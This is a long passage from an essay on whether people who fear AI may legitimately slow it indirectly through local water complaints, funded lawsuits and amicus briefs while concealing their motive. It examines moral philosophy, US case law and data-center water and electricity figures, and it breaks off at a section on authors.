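The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that the intention behind an act seldom settles whether the act is permissible. His view therefore gives limited support to critics who allege bad faith. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a review of the book, Gibbard illustrates the idea with a tyrant who does what morality demands by sparing an innocent man from torture, but does so only to get good publicity.

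Scanlon thinks we tend to confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether she decided to do it in the right way. His part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility* discusses an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A patient is dying in great pain, and the only drug that will relieve it will also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and enjoys giving him the drug. Her malice is a serious fault, but it doesn't follow that she must withhold the drug or that he should have to wait for a kinder doctor.

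Clara is like the doctor in that she may point out the threat to the wells, if it is a good reason to refuse the permit, even though she doesn't care about them. Her indifference does change what Scanlon calls the *meaning* of the act, which is the significance, for her and for others, of her willingness to do it for the reason she did. Neighbors who discover her indifference could reasonably stop thinking of her as a friend, even if they were glad of the figures.

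But Scanlon makes exceptions, and they cover much of what critics of indirect slowing object to. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) describes them. In "expression" cases, someone pretends to be moved by certain reasons, like a man who feigns concern for a rich relative's health because he hopes to inherit. In "expectation" cases, other people deal with someone only because they assume he has certain reasons. The relative, for example, may be generous to the man only because she believes his concern is genuine. Intention matters in these cases because people have a more basic duty not to mislead others about their intentions or take advantage of others' mistaken beliefs about those intentions.

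In the earlier paper, Scanlon gives the example of telling a close friend about his plans to run for office and his strategy, when she secretly intends to run for the same post. It would be wrong for her to let him go on. She has not lied, but he is confiding in her on a false assumption and would stop if he knew the truth.

These exceptions apply to Clara because she introduced herself as a resident worried about water. If she had only read out the figures, she would have expressed no motive, and the commissioners would have had little to complain about. Now suppose she only reads out the figures and is then invited to join the committee that will negotiate with the company. The other members tell her the lowest offer they would accept, and she doesn't tell them that she intends to sabotage any offer. She is now in the position of Scanlon's friend, and her silence is wrong, although it wasn't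 wrong to keep quiet about her motive at the hearing.

So the reply that a true complaint deceives nobody about the harm is correct, but it defends only an advocate who gives officials accurate information and does not fake a motive. It does not defend Clara's description of herself or her silence on the committee, because there she misleads people about her intentions rather than about the water. It also does not defend anyone who makes false claims.

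A complaint can be true in every sentence and still mislead people about the harm. Masley describes an influential headline that left readers thinking a data center's normal operation had dried up people's taps, when the story was about its construction. An advocate also deceives her listeners about the harm if she quotes the part of a report that helps her and omits the part that would change their minds. The reply therefore works only if the complaint also leaves a true overall impression.

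Premise 3 also accuses the advocate of using allies as tools. Scanlon again separates what a person may do from the attitude with which they do it. Treating people as ends in themselves can mean treating them only in ways they could not reasonably refuse to authorise, or it can mean seeing their interests and claims as reasons in their own right. Lillehammer's summary gives the example of a mafioso who for once pays for his restaurant meal, just because he feels like showing off. He acts permissibly, because he pays what he owes, but he shows the owner no real respect.

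The funder of the artists' lawsuit could be in the same position. If he is open with the artists and leaves them free to settle, he has not wronged them, even if he cares nothing for art. But if he secretly plans to push them to reject a good settlement, he is wrongly using them, because they could reasonably refuse to authorise that.

Lillehammer thinks Scanlon gives intention too small a role. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that judges threw you out of a talent contest in disgust. The story is true and would have come out anyway, but he tells it purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that this is wrong because it is an act of humiliation, and that we can't describe it as one without mentioning his intention. A critic of indirect slowing could say the same about someone who befriends a grieving family in order to get a test case against a chatbot company. The critic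 then wouldn't need to show that the family would have acted differently had they known the motive. This argument applies to feigned friendship and similar acts, but it would be hard to extend to a stranger who hands over an accurate report.

### Masley's argument from honesty

Masley belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many AI safety advocates come from it, and many people ask him why he doesn't go along with false claims about data centers for the sake of AI safety. His answer, in a 2026 essay, is mostly about how people with extreme beliefs should behave.

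Safety advocates ask the public to accept that machines may outthink humans within a lifetime, and that this could end very badly. Masley believes these claims but calls them extreme and wild. He thinks people are right to notice that extreme beliefs often serve as excuses for overriding normal social rules, so advocates have to keep showing that they aren't using theirs this way. If they lie about something as simple as a water statistic, observers may conclude that they hold the belief because of what it lets them get away with, or that they have such contempt for rival views that no argument could change their minds. Either would be a good reason not to listen to them.

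Masley asks the reader to imagine having worked out in the 1930s, from the discovery of the neutron, that nuclear weapons were possible. You could not have known exactly how they would be dangerous, so you would have needed other people to find the mistakes in your account. If you had used rhetorical tricks to persuade people, others with different convictions would have had just as much reason to do the same. Masley expects that people would then have split into hostile camps, too invested in their positions to adjust when the weapons arrived. He thinks he has many blind spots about AI, and he doesn't want to damage the debate that might correct them.

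He also argues that AI safety depends on judgment under great uncertainty, and that a movement that grows by spreading bad statistics will attract people who think lazily about AI, especially those who refuse to question the statistics afterwards. He does not want to shun people who once believed the false claims about water, since everyone has been taken in by something, but he objects to using such claims for outreach.

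Masley does not accuse safety advocates of having done this. To his knowledge, no AI safety group spreads false data center statistics, and most of those he knows will patiently explain what is wrong with the water claims if asked. He says nobody in effective altruism has suggested that he lie about data centers' water use, and nobody senior there or in AI safety has asked him to keep quiet. His testimony is useful because such groups would be likely to pressure someone who publicly corrects these statistics. But he is a member of the movement who says he wants to show it at its best, and he allows that his views may reflect a wish to make his beliefs fit together conveniently. His testimony also concerns only false statistics, so it leaves open whether anyone has campaigned on accurate ones while concealing their motive.

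Masley's argument is strongest against false claims, which neither mixed motives nor the truth of some other complaint can excuse. It is weaker against keeping quiet about a reason. Masley does say that treating people respectfully often involves stating one's own beliefs clearly, so he would presumably want Clara to mention AI. But the ordinary rules of honesty he is defending don't require people at public meetings to list all their reasons, although they do forbid her to invent one.

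One reader objected in a comment on the essay that it is hard to show that honesty gets rewarded, because people make up stories about effective altruists however honest they are. Still, their record of honesty had made this reader more sympathetic to them. Most of Masley's reasons against lying concern consequences, such as the quality of the debate and of the people who join it. They show that a lie can fail in ways the liar hasn't considered, but they don't answer someone who has considered all of this and still believes a particular lie would succeed.

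### Whether extreme danger excuses deception

If premise 4 is true, it supplies that answer. Schwartzman observes that in ordinary moral thinking, the duty to tell the truth constrains what we do whether or not doing so has good results. In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels argue from welfare to a similar conclusion. People want not to have false beliefs, and if getting what one wants is part of a good life, a false belief can be part of a harm and not merely its cause. On this account, a lie can wrong people who never find out and lose nothing else by it.

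Neither argument shows that deception is wrong no matter what is at stake. If deceiving people is a harm, a greater harm could outweigh it. Schwartzman himself allows a very narrow exception for extraordinary cases, in which a judge may be justified in exceeding his authority. Someone who fears extinction will say that no case is more extraordinary. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding, and the same reasoning seems to permit misleading a county commission to save everyone.

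Anna's case differs from that of the murderer at the door. The murderer has no claim to the truth, whereas the commissioners and residents have done nothing wrong and are trying to make a decision that belongs to them. The person at the door can see the danger, while informed people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Lying may also be the only way to save the victim, but Anna gave her evidence about the wells without hiding anything, so concealment gains only the chance of success that openness would have lost.

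The size of that gain is easy to misjudge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Clara's concealment raises the chance that the county refuses the permit from 40 to 45 percent, and that a refusal lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Her concealment then lowers the chance of extinction by one in 20 billion. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 0.4 lives on average, the same as a 40 percent chance of saving one person, and many people would tell a lie for that. The gain is larger if she counts future generations.

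But almost any lie would pass this test, because the number of lives is so large that a tiny, unverifiable probability is enough. The test would justify inventing a survey of the wells. Someone who thought AI would soon cure major diseases could use the same calculation to justify hiding a real survey. The most serious problem for the excuse is that it would also justify exaggerating the danger of AI. If an advocate lies whenever the stakes are high enough, her listeners have no reason to believe what she says about the stakes.

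So extreme danger does little to excuse an advocate who makes false claims. To have an excuse like the one for lying to the murderer, she would need an emergency that did not rest on her word alone and a lie that was likely to avert it. A dispute over one building's permit offers neither. Danger is a more plausible excuse for silence about motive, which is a smaller wrong. An advocate who merely leaves AI out of her testimony, without posing as something else, hardly needs an excuse. One who sits on the residents' committee without disclosing her motive does need one, and danger is a poor excuse there too, because her allies are risking their own money and wells on the assumption that she wants what they want.

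## How courts treat claims brought for another purpose

Suppose the county approves the data center, and Clara joins her neighbors in suing to overturn the permit. The company learns that she cares about AI and not about the wells, and asks the judge to dismiss the case. An American judge will usually refuse if the neighbors' legal claim is sound, because courts look mainly at the merits of a claim and examine the motive behind it only in particular circumstances.

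Courts do insist that the plaintiff has suffered, or will suffer, some harm. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court turned away an environmental group that had sued to stop a Disney ski resort in a Californian valley, because the group claimed only a special interest in conservation and had not said that its members used the valley. The Court added that a plaintiff with an injury of her own may also argue for the public interest. A resident whose well is threatened can therefore sue even if she mostly fears human extinction from AI, but someone with only that fear will struggle to get into federal court. This is one reason why efforts to slow AI indirectly need people with a grievance of their own.

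### When motive matters in a lawsuit

The leading case on ulterior motives began as a copyright suit. Columbia Pictures and seven other studios sued a resort hotel in Palm Springs, California, that rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. The hotel's owners also hoped to sell disc players to other hotels, which would compete with a cable service that carried Columbia's films. The owners replied that the suit was a sham to cover an attempt to monopolize, which violated antitrust law.

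People who petition the government, including by suing, are generally immune from antitrust liability, but the immunity does not cover shams. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sham suit must first be objectively baseless, so that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". A court may examine the motive only if the suit is baseless, and it then looks for an attempt to hurt a competitor through the process of suing, whatever the outcome. Columbia had lost its copyright claim, but its suit was not baseless because other courts had accepted its argument in similar cases.

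The hotel had asked for something close to the independence test. It wanted the studios to be liable if they did not care about the outcome, or if they would not have sued without a predatory motive. The Court rejected both ideas and refused to let the hotel investigate whether the possible damages were too small to justify the cost of suing, which is the kind of evidence a critic of indirect slowing would want. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result and thought courts could presume "every litigant intends harm to his adversary", but he warned that a suit might still be unreasonable if it could win only something trivial.

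This test belongs to antitrust law, so it does not directly govern a charity's suit against an AI company. The Court applied similar reasoning to labor law in *BE&K Construction Co. v. NLRB* (2002), where it rejected a federal agency's rule for punishing employers who lost reasonable lawsuits brought to retaliate against unions. It did not decide whether an employer could be punished for a reasonable suit it would never have filed except to impose the costs of litigation. The law might be similarly unsettled for a funder who expected to lose and wanted only to tie up a developer's engineers in depositions. Filing many suits at once, as Remmelt Ellen proposed, is not a sham if the suits have merit, though a series of baseless suits can be.

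A company can also sue the people who sued it. For a claim of wrongful civil proceedings, it must prove both that they lacked probable cause and that they acted for an improper purpose. Abuse of process is a separate tort that can apply even when the original claim was valid. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law, defines it as using a legal process primarily for a purpose it was not designed to serve. The classic example is the English case *Grainger v. Hill* (1838), in which two lenders had a shipowner arrested over a debt that was not yet due, to make him hand over the ship's register, without which he could not sail.

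An ulterior motive alone does not establish this tort. The *Restatement*'s commentary excludes people who use a process for its proper purpose while also acting out of spite or hoping for some other benefit, and many states require an improper act beyond filing the suit. An artist who wants a copyright ruling because it would slow AI is still asking for something copyright suits are meant to provide. It would be riskier to subpoena a developer's confidential records and then offer to drop the demand if the company cancelled an unrelated model. The distinction is harder to draw in settlement talks, because parties often agree to things that no court could have ordered.

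Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure comes closest to a ban on bad motives. A lawyer who signs a complaint certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that it has an adequate basis in law and fact and that it is not brought for an improper purpose, such as harassment, "unnecessary delay" or running up the cost of the litigation. "Unnecessary delay" most naturally means delay in the lawsuit. Plaintiffs often seek injunctions in order to delay the defendant's project, and that is not generally considered improper.

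Appeals courts have differed over how to treat mixed motives under Rule 11. In *Sussman v. Bank of Israel* (1995), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that courts should not penalise someone for seeking relief that the law supports merely because one of several purposes was improper. The Fourth Circuit was stricter in *In re Kunstler* (1990). Civil rights lawyers had sued officials in North Carolina, announced the suit at a press conference and dropped it a few months later. The trial judge found that they had wanted publicity and leverage in a related criminal case. The appeals court agreed that they had broken the rule, saying that lawyers may have additional purposes but that their purpose of vindicating rights in court must be "central and sincere". The complaint was also poorly grounded, so the case does not show how the court would have treated a sound one.

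### Paying for someone else's case

In 1956 Virginia passed a law to stop the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from recruiting plaintiffs for civil rights suits. The organisation's lawyers explained the law on school segregation at meetings of parents and handed out forms authorising the lawyers to sue on the parents' behalf. The NAACP paid for the cases it backed. In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected this work as political expression and association. Justice William Brennan wrote that the NAACP used litigation to achieve equal treatment, not to settle private disputes.

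*Button* is the best precedent for a group that wants to back other people's suits to advance a larger goal. But the NAACP was open about its goal, and Brennan relied on the lack of evidence that its interests seriously conflicted with its clients'. Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting, thought such a conflict was likely, since a family might gain more from a compromise than from the organisation's policy of full desegregation. Derrick Bell, who had worked on many school desegregation cases as a civil rights lawyer, argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that the interests had conflicted, with lawyers pressing for racial balance when many black parents cared more about the quality of their children's schools.

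Professional rules for lawyers address this conflict by letting the client decide whether to settle. Most states base their rules on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which allow a lawyer to accept payment from an outsider only if the client gives informed consent, the outsider does not interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer keeps the client's secrets. So even someone who paid for the artists' entire suit against OpenAI could not order the lawyer to turn down a royalty deal that the artists wanted.

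These rules bind lawyers, not funders. A funder can still pick a client who is unwilling to compromise, or stop paying once the case no longer serves the funder's purpose. English common law used to treat paying for a stranger's lawsuit as a wrong in itself, but many American states have abandoned or narrowed that doctrine. Disclosure rules vary by court. Since 2021, the federal district court in New Jersey has required parties to name certain outside funders, including some who want a result other than money, and to say whether the funder must approve a settlement.

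Peter Thiel's campaign against Gawker shows how much the law allows. In 2007 one of Gawker's sites published an article saying that Thiel was gay. In 2012 Gawker posted part of a sex tape of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan. Bollea sued for invasion of privacy, and Thiel secretly paid for the suit. In March 2016 a Florida jury, which did not know about Thiel's funding, awarded Bollea $140 million. Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June, and its main site closed in August. Bollea later settled for $31 million.

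After *Forbes* revealed his role that May, Thiel told the *New York Times* that he had spent about $10 million, and that it was "less about revenge and more about specific deterrence". Bollea's lawyers also dropped a claim that Gawker's insurer might have had to cover. That decision is hard to explain if they only wanted the largest payment, because a plaintiff who wants money usually tries to keep an insurer in the case.

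Thiel's secret funding did not make Bollea's suit against Gawker a sham. Bollea had a real grievance, and under *Professional Real Estate Investors* a winning lawsuit is by definition a reasonable one. Rule 11 would have been little help to Gawker, because Thiel had not signed anything and the claim was strong enough to persuade a jury. No court ruled that the funding was unlawful.

### Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

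Someone who wants to use the courts against AI companies need not act in secret, as Thiel did. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, states publicly on its fundraising page that its main focus is catastrophic risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. Its president, Tyler Whitmer, was a commercial litigator for over 15 years. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) advertised a public talk by him on lawsuits as a tool for AI safety, and gave suicides linked to chatbots and autonomous agents as examples of the legal questions involved.

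In *xAI v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It sued in December 2025 and asked for an injunction to suspend the law, but a federal judge denied the request on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. xAI appealed, and in July 2026 LASST led 28 scholars and civil society groups in filing an *amicus* brief, an argument from people who are not parties to the case. They asked the appeals court to leave the judge's decision in place.

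LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the required summary to an ingredient label. Its arguments concern consumers, public health, child safety and privacy. Parents, for example, may want to know whether a developer trained their child's chatbot on data known to contain images of child abuse. LASST never mentions catastrophe in the argument or in the description of its interest in the case. The word "catastrophic" appears only in the appendix, in an entry about one signatory's employer.

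The appeals court was considering whether California had a good enough reason for the law, so LASST's own reasons for caring about it gave neither side a legal argument. A critic might still call LASST's brief a pretext. California's legislators had cited bias, privacy and copyright, and LASST defended the law partly on those grounds. If LASST believes what it wrote, it was sincere in Schwartzman's sense, though the brief was not fully candid. Signatories did not have to hide who they were. Safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project signed alongside the National Association of Voice Actors, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

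LASST was also open about the larger stakes. Its brief argues that the court's reasoning will shape the constitutional limits on AI regulation generally. LASST's senior counsel, Ben Rashkovich, made the same point in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, which reports that a broad ruling for the company could undermine disclosure rules in California, Illinois and New York. Some of those rules concern catastrophic risk, so LASST has an obvious reason to defend a law about training data.

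This is a good example of openness but only a loose example of indirect slowing. Summarising a dataset will hardly delay anyone, and the brief points out that xAI had already published a disclosure under the law without going out of business. LASST's work on biotechnology is closer to indirect slowing. It has filed briefs in lawsuits over the origins of COVID-19, seeking outcomes that would deter dangerous research on pathogens, and has explained its concern about such research on a public forum. The Center for Humane Technology is similarly open in *Policy in Action* about chatbot suits it helped launch and hopes will set precedents for AI regulation.

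### The reasons governments give

Federal agencies have to explain their decisions, and courts can reject a false explanation. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But records showed that he had pursued the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

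In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of five that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's only stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived". Roberts explained that agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and that accepting invented reasons would defeat that purpose. The Court would not let the decision stand, even though a different majority found that Ross had enough evidence to support it.

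Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency also had unstated ones, and that judges should look beyond the official record only after a strong showing of bad faith. If state courts took the same approach, an environmental agency could pause data center permits because it was worried about both water and AI, but not if its staff had decided to slow AI and then searched for a water problem to justify the pause.

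Courts give legislatures more latitude. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Federal law left the economics of power plants to the states but reserved radiation safety for federal regulators. California said its concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to send their waste might become very expensive or have to close. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted this and declined to look for the state's "true motive". It reasoned that legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that there was little point in looking because California could stop nuclear construction on economic grounds anyway.

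But the Court also said that a ban based on fear of radiation would have been invalid. Because the same ban could be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason behind it, legislators had an incentive to give economic reasons. Congress would create a similar incentive if it reserved the dangers of frontier AI for federal regulators and left water, electricity and land use to the states. A state law motivated by fear of an AI catastrophe would then be safer from legal challenge if legislators justified it by citing water use.

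The problem came up again in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019). Virginia had banned uranium mining, which states may regulate, but a mining company argued that legislators were really worried about the later processing and its waste, which are federal matters. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that investigating motives could lead to state legislators being deposed and discourage open debate, and that identical laws might be upheld in one state and struck down in another. Only two justices joined his opinion. Three others upheld the ban but thought he discussed motive more than the case required, and the dissenters argued that the Court's precedents made purpose relevant. Courts do examine legislators' purposes in some constitutional cases, such as those about racial discrimination.

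### Seven County and the narrowing of environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, but it does not require them to reject harmful projects. Opponents who win a NEPA case therefore often gain only a better study and a delay, though delay may have been their goal.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A federal board had approved it after a study of more than 3,600 pages. Environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, persuaded an appeals court that the board should also have studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle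 County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the Court told judges to defer to agencies about how much to study. The Court also held that an agency need not analyse separate projects outside its control.

In his majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that NEPA had become a "blunt and haphazard tool" for project opponents "who may not always be entirely motivated by concern for the environment" (quoted in Howe, *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*). He thought courts had helped these opponents slow or block many projects, and that agencies afraid of litigation had responded by writing ever longer studies.

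The Court's remark about motives was not part of its binding ruling, and Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen* calls it "forceful dicta". The Court did not find that Eagle County or the environmental groups were insincere. Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds, reasoning that the board had no power to reject the railway over harm its cargo might do.

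NEPA faced other pressures. Kranz and Perls describe frustration with it across the political spectrum, including among developers of projects meant to help the environment. Congress had already shortened many reviews in 2023, and in February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rules that had coordinated reviews across the government. So it is hard to say how much difference the suspicion of misuse made. But the majority complained about delay throughout its reasoning. Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA* says that the majority also noted complaints from outside parties that environmental groups often used the law against renewable energy.

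The new rule also applies to sincere opponents. A town that fears pollution from the drilling a new railway would serve now has less chance of forcing a federal agency to study it. The town can still insist that the agency consider the effects of the railway itself, including some that occur far away. The ruling probably does limited damage to local campaigns against data centers, because NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make. It may not speed up construction, either. Kranz and Perls think opponents may sue more often if agencies use the ruling to cut short their reviews and public comment.

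### Lawful and legitimate

Judges have reasons to avoid examining a plaintiff's motives, and those reasons do not apply to neighbors or voters. Such an inquiry is expensive, and defendants could use it to harass the people who sue them. Letting Clara's suit go ahead therefore does not mean that a judge approves of her conduct.

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), which established antitrust immunity for petitioning. Railroads had run a publicity campaign against the trucking industry and passed off their own material as the spontaneous views of independent people and civic groups. Justice Hugo Black called the deception "reprehensible" but held that it made no difference under antitrust law. The Court later said that misrepresentations condoned in politics lose their immunity in court.

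A lawful tactic can therefore fail to be *legitimate*, which here means that the people it affects have good reason to accept it as a fair use of power. Gawker's readers could agree that Bollea deserved to win and still object that a billionaire had secretly paid to punish a publisher. The reverse is also possible. Virginia's highest court had ruled that the NAACP was breaking state law by recruiting plaintiffs, but the parents who signed its forms could know who would sue on their behalf and what the NAACP hoped to achieve.

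## Whether the harms are real and deserve redress

The parents in the NAACP's school cases had a right to equal schools, and they would still have had it if the organisation's lawyers had cared only about setting a precedent. Defenders of indirect slowing make the same point about residents near data centers, authors and bereaved families. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm is real.
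2. The victim's claim to redress does not depend on why anyone helps.
3. So helping the victim to get redress is legitimate.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. A careless driver who breaks a cyclist's leg owes her compensation, even if her brother pays for her lawyer only because he hates cars.

Premise 1 needs more care, because people can be harmed without being owed anything. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery is worse off but has no claim against it. The argument therefore works only if a harm has happened, or probably will, and someone ought to put it right. The grievances against AI companies differ a good deal on both points.

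### Water

Data centers use water mainly to cool their computers. Many evaporate it, which saves electricity but removes the water from the local supply. *Withdrawal* means all the water a facility takes, and *consumption* means the part it does not return. Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, estimates that a typical data center consumes 74 percent of what it withdraws.

Data centers use a small share of the nation's water. American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes Masley's estimate that the country consumes about 132 billion gallons a day. Data centers directly use about 47 million gallons a day, or roughly 0.04 percent of that. Masley gives 0.2 percent because he also counts water used to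 generate their electricity. The Congressional Research Service repeats a trade association's figure of 2 percent for direct use, but that figure can't be right if the 17 billion total is correct, since 2 percent would be almost a trillion gallons a year.

Estimates of the water used to generate data centers' electricity vary more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, put this indirect use at 12 times the direct use in 2023, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. But *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally sides with the technology industry, points out that the laboratory includes water used by hydroelectric dams, which other federal estimates leave out.

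Critics of the industry have the better case when they talk about particular towns. Data centers need the most water on the hottest days, when evaporative cooling works hardest. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data center's peak daily water use is often six times its average, and sometimes more than ten times. One that averages half a million gallons a day might need three million on a hot August day, and the local utility must have the pipes and treatment plants to supply it.

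Many water utilities don't have enough spare capacity to meet a data center's peak demand. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment, modest by current standards, needs a peak supply of about 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day if it uses evaporative cooling. In the last national survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had on average 0.84 million gallons a day to spare. When a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water".

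Companies can often pay to fix this. One has committed up to $400 million to water infrastructure around its data centers in Louisiana. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity that American data centers will need by 2030 at around $10 billion, though their highest estimate is $58 billion. But the work can be slow. An Indiana project that will supply a data center should take about six years, and finding and developing a new water source can take 20 years.

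One of the weaker complaints also comes from Newton County. The dry-taps headline that Masley criticised was about a Meta data center there. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) repeats the story without making clear that it concerned construction. It also claims that cooling AI servers could take 720 billion gallons a year by 2028. Han and colleagues expect all American data centers to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030. If Han and colleagues are right, the group's figure is about five to nine times too high.

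### The error in *Empire of AI*

The best-known mistake about data centers and water appeared in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao. She wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents.

Google had told the Chilean government that the data center could use 169 liters a second, which is 5,329,584,000 liters a year. Hao divided this by the residents' annual use, which a government document gave as 5,097,946 liters, and got a ratio of 1,045. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading*, noticed that the document's figure would leave each resident with about 0.2 liters a day, far less than a person needs to drink. He guessed that the figure was in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters.

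Hao (2025) confirmed that the document had used the wrong unit, thanked him and published a correction. The residents had used 5,097,946,720 liters, so the data center could use 1.045 times as much water as they did. The corrected sentence states that the data center could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos.

They still disagree about the 169 liters. Masley objected that this was the most Google could draw, and that a Google data center in Oregon had used only about 20 percent of a similar limit. He guessed that the Chilean one would use about a million gallons a day and put this at 3 percent of the supply of the wider water system, which serves 650,000 people. (The correct figure is 2.6 percent, since a million gallons a day is about 1.4 billion liters a year.) Hao replied that nobody knows how far below its limit an unbuilt data center will stay, and that companies sometimes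 ask for a higher limit later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three data centers by 48 percent.

Masley's discount makes sense for estimating how much water a data center will use in a year. Meta's Louisiana site, for instance, has registered to use more than 23 million gallons a day but expects to average 1.5 million. A utility has to be able to deliver any maximum it promises, though, so the maximum is the better guide to whether a town has enough capacity.

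Hao also corrected her claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year worldwide by 2027. That figure was an estimate of withdrawals. The researchers she cited put consumption at about a tenth of that, because power plants return most of the water they take.

### Electricity bills

Data centers use a much larger share of the country's electricity than of its water. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, reports Lawrence Berkeley's estimate that they use about 4.5 percent of the electricity now and will use 9.5 to 15 percent by 2030. The laboratory expects them to cause more than 40 percent of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years.

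A new data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills, depending on who pays for new power plants and lines. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and 100,000 households, so each pays $1,000. A data center arrives that uses as much electricity as 50,000 households and pays the same rate. If the utility has capacity to spare, each household's share falls to $667. If it has to spend another $80 million a year on plants and lines, the share rises to $1,200. If the data center instead pays only that $80 million, households still pay $1,000.

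Defenders of data centers can point to a 2025 study by Ryan Wiser and colleagues, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle, which found that states where electricity demand had grown over the previous five years tended to have smaller price increases. They warned that this might not last.

It already seems to have stopped in PJM, the grid region that stretches from Washington, D.C., to Chicago. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the year beginning June 2025 to data centers, including some not yet built. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors found in 2024 that data centers were paying their fair share. But they estimated that continued growth could add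 $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, on top of inflation.

Campaigners on both sides claim more than this evidence supports. Food & Water Watch emphasises that residential electricity prices rose 31 percent between 2020 and 2025, but consumer prices in general rose by about a quarter. *Data Centers*, from the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, asserts that there is "simply no evidence" that data centers raise prices, and relies on an analysis of the number of data centers. Counting data centers in each state would miss the PJM increase, because customers in all 13 PJM states share the cost wherever the data centers are.

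Households in PJM have a good claim to redress. American regulators generally try to charge each group of customers for the costs it causes, and these households are paying for capacity that somebody else needs.

### The turbines in Memphis

xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply enough electricity. According to Food & Water Watch, 35 turbines without permits could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. These gases contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma, and nearby neighborhoods already have the state's highest rates of emergency visits for asthma. The group also says that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site rose by almost 80 percent, and cites an estimate that the pollution causes $160 million a year in health damage.

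The company maintained that the turbines were temporary and did not need permits in their first year. In July 2025 the county health department gave it a permit for 15 turbines. The city had paid for air tests that June, which found no dangerous levels of the ten pollutants they measured. Environmental lawyers objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

A rise in peak levels doesn't show how much more pollution residents breathe on an average day, and the $160 million figure comes from a model rather than hospital records. Food & Water Watch also mentions that the neighborhood's cancer rate is four times the national average. The turbines can't have caused that, because xAI only arrived in 2024 and most cancers take years to develop. But people already in poor health are more vulnerable to extra pollution. Residents also had a grievance that didn't depend on measuring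 the harm, because xAI had been running the turbines without the public review that a permit requires.

### Authors and their books

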